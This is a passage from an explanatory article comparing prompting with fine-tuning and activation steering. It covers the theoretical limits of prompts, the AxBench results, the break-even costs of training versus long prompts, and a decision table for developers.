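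Other comparisons start where most developers do today, with a model that its makers have already fine-tuned into a chatbot. The gap between prompting and further training is smaller in these comparisons. BPO's rewritten requests did about as well as DPO training on Vicuna, and specs written from 20 pairs improved Qwen 2.5 32B about as much as DPO with 1,000 pairs. Such a model has already learned to hold a conversation and follow instructions, so the prompt only has to specify which instructions to follow. These models were also small or old, and prompting may compare better or worse with further training on a leading model of 2026.

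### What a prompt can't add

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, argue that a prompt can bring out skills a model already has but can't create entirely new ones. Their argument is about attention, the part of the network that sets how much each position in a text draws on the earlier ones. They study prefixes, trained vectors placed before the text at every layer. Most prefixes correspond to no text, but every text prompt corresponds to some prefix, so a prompt can't do anything a prefix can't.

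Let $A_{ij}$ be the share of attention that position $i$ gives to position $j$ without a prefix. If a one-vector prefix takes a share $a_i$ of the attention, the new share is

$$A'_{ij} = (1 - a_i)\,A_{ij}.$$

Suppose a word gives 60 percent of its attention to one earlier word and 40 percent to another. If the prefix takes half, the shares become 30 and 20 percent, but their ratio is still three to two. The output of the attention layer changes from $t_i$ to

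$$t'_i = (1 - a_i)\,t_i + a_i v,$$

where $v$ is a vector that depends on the prefix but not on the rest of the text. The prefix therefore pushes every position in the same direction, more or less strongly. Fine-tuning can change the ratios themselves.

The researchers tested this on very small networks. One had learned to sort digits in ascending order. Full fine-tuning taught it to sort in descending order with 85 percent accuracy, while the best prefix had zero accuracy. Another network had learned four tasks and performed one at random because the input didn't indicate which to do. A prefix made it do the chosen task correctly at least 90 percent of the time. In a deeper network with the same four tasks, a prefix could combine two of them, sorting the digits and adding one to each, with 93 percent accuracy. When the task was to count how often each digit occurred, a prefix reached 1 percent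 accuracy.

The argument rests on several assumptions:

- The model's weights come from ordinary training and stay fixed. Petrov and colleagues themselves construct an artificial network that a single trained vector can control completely.
- The formulas hold exactly for one attention layer whose other inputs don't change. In a real network, the prefix alters what the next layer receives and so can change the attention there. The researchers give evidence that this doesn't remove the limit, but not a general proof.
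- The rest of the text is the same with and without the prefix. A prompt that gets the model to write out its reasoning changes that text, and later steps can then use it.

Other researchers dispute the explanation for this limit more than the limit itself. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) found that prefixes can significantly change the attention patterns of real language models and still perform badly, so the poor performance may have another cause. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) finds a similar limit using Bayesian inference. For example, if a model has learned to predict flips of coins with every possible bias, a run of heads in the prompt will make it predict more heads. But no run of flips will make it predict as if the coin must be one of exactly two kinds, because more flips only narrow its estimate around a single value. Even trained vectors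 couldn't fully overcome this limit, while changing the weights allowed more flexibility.

*Skill Neologisms* (2026) states the condition informally: a new task must not be too different from those in the model's original training. A leading chatbot has learned so many skills that few office tasks should be too different. If a prompt fails, it is more likely to lack the right facts or to conflict with one of the model's strong habits.

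Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that no fixed model can be prompted into every possible task with ordinary text, even with quite long prompts. Petrov and colleagues give a simple count that shows why. If a model has a vocabulary of ten tokens, and both the question and the answer are one token long, there are $10^{10}$ ways to assign answers to questions, but the ten possible one-token prompts can select at most ten of them.

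Yu and colleagues also show that a prompt much shorter than the task usually can't make a model succeed if it fails without one. With a prompt much longer than the task, the model tends to give the same answer to different questions. They prove that finding the best prompt is NP-hard, so no known method is guaranteed to find it quickly in every case. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that no good prompt exists. These proofs measure success by how likely the model is to produce predetermined answers, but raters may accept many different answers.

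According to one of their results, good performance on a set of examples carries over reliably to new ones only if the number of examples grows roughly in proportion to the prompt's length. Fifty examples are far too few for an optimizer picking a 2,000-token prompt. A prompt that someone wrote for known reasons may need fewer examples than the result requires, since the proof also has to cover unlucky choices of prompt.

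### Prompts against changes inside the model

Activation steering is an option between writing a prompt and retraining a model. It adds a vector to the model's activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes as it processes text. The vector represents a concept, and adding a larger multiple of it should produce more of that concept in the response.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting, fine-tuning and steering on two instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models. The task was to work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into responses to unrelated requests. Most methods were tested on 500 concepts. For prompting, a language model wrote an instruction for each concept to go before the request. The fine-tuning methods used 72 sample responses per concept.

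An LLM judge scored each response 0, 1 or 2 on each of three criteria, which were including the concept, answering the request and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero, so a fluent response that includes the concept but ignores the request scores zero.

| Method | What it changes | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The text | 0.71 | 1.07 |
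| LoReFT | Activations, through trained edits | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| LoRA | A small set of added weights | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 | Activations, along one trained direction | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference in means | Activations, along the average difference between examples | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations, along a feature found without labels | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Prompting tied with LoReFT on the smaller model and beat it only on the larger one. Larger models can make better use of an instruction, which suggests that prompting's lead might grow on today's chatbots.

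Sparse autoencoders are separate networks that split activations into thousands of features, each ideally representing one concept. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench underestimated them. When they chose and labeled the features using labeled data, the method came close to LoRA's reference score. That is a large improvement, but LoRA scored well below prompting on AxBench.

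It is easy to ask a model in words to mention a bridge, so the test suits prompts. The test doesn't measure whether people prefer the responses, and it provides little evidence about habits such as flattery, which a model may keep even when told to stop. The fine-tuned models might also have done better with more than 72 examples. But for a developer who wants a particular subject or style, AxBench gives no reason to start with anything more complicated than a prompt.

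### When a prompt costs more than training

A prompt adds to the cost of every request, while training is mostly a one-off expense. Let $F$ be the cost of training, $n$ the number of prompt tokens that training makes unnecessary, $c$ the price per token, and $s$ the extra cost of running the trained model for one request. Training pays for itself after

$$N = \frac{F}{nc - s}$$

requests, provided that $nc$ is larger than $s$.

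Suppose the prompt has 2,000 tokens, about the length of URIAL with eight examples instead of three, and the product handles 10,000 requests a day. Assume that input costs $2 per million tokens, or $0.20 if the provider can reuse its computation on the prompt. Assume also that training costs $8,000, made up of $3,000 for 1,000 preference pairs, $4,800 for staff time and $200 for computing.

| Situation | Saving per request | Requests to break even | Time |
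|---|---|---|---|
| Full price for the prompt | $0.0040 | 2 million | 200 days |
| Full price, but 500 tokens of facts must stay | $0.0030 | 2.7 million | 267 days |
| Reduced price for a reused prompt | $0.0004 | 20 million | 5.5 years |
| Reduced price, and the trained model costs $0.001 more per request | None | Never | Never |

The discount for reused text affects the break-even point most. A fixed system prompt normally qualifies, and few developers would keep one model for the five and a half years it would then take to break even. Context distillation would save the $3,000 for preference pairs, lowering the break-even point at full price from 2 million requests to 1.25 million. But developers have to pay for training again each time they move to a new model, while they can usually carry over most of a prompt.

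The InstructGPT figures allow a rough comparison of training and prompting by computing rather than price. The reinforcement learning stage for the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days, less than 2 percent of what GPT-3's original training took. Processing one token takes about two operations per weight, so a model with 175 billion weights needs about $7 \times 10^{14}$ operations to process a 2,000-token prompt. The reinforcement learning stage therefore used as much computing as processing that prompt about 7 million times. Training also required paying labelers.

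Cost alone will therefore rarely justify training for a small product, but better responses can justify it much sooner. If training prevents one complaint in every thousand requests and each complaint costs $5 to handle, it saves half a cent per request, which is more than the whole prompt costs at full price.

### Making the choice

The developer should first try several quite different prompts, including one with good examples, and read a few hundred responses to see whether the wanted behavior ever appears. If none of 300 responses shows the behavior, its true rate under those prompts is probably below 1 percent.

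The result also determines which kind of training makes sense. The formula for ideal preference training multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by a factor that depends on the reward. A behavior with a probability of 5 percent therefore needs a reward lead of only about $2.9\beta$ to reach 50 percent, but one with a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the reward. If the behavior never appears, preference pairs drawn from the model's own responses won't contain it, so the developer needs to write examples of it and fine-tune on those first. Align-Pro's bound has a related limit, since no rewriter can reduce the distance between the frozen model and the ideally trained one.

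If the behavior appears only under a long or awkward prompt, anyone who can train the model can use context distillation. If it appears reliably under a short prompt, training may have nothing left to improve.

| Question | A prompt is probably enough | Further training is worth testing |
|---|---|---|
| Does the wanted behavior ever appear under any prompt? | Yes, reliably | Sometimes: train on preference pairs. Never: fine-tune on written examples first |
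| How much preference data is there? | A few dozen pairs | About 1,000 pairs or more, from requests like the product's own |
| Who can change the weights? | Only the company that sells the model | The developer, or a provider that offers training |
| How many requests will the product handle? | Fewer than the break-even number, or the provider discounts reused text | Many more than the break-even number, on a task and a model that will stay the same |
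| Do people need to read and edit the rules? | Yes, for example because policies change or an auditor must see them | No, testing the model's behavior is enough |
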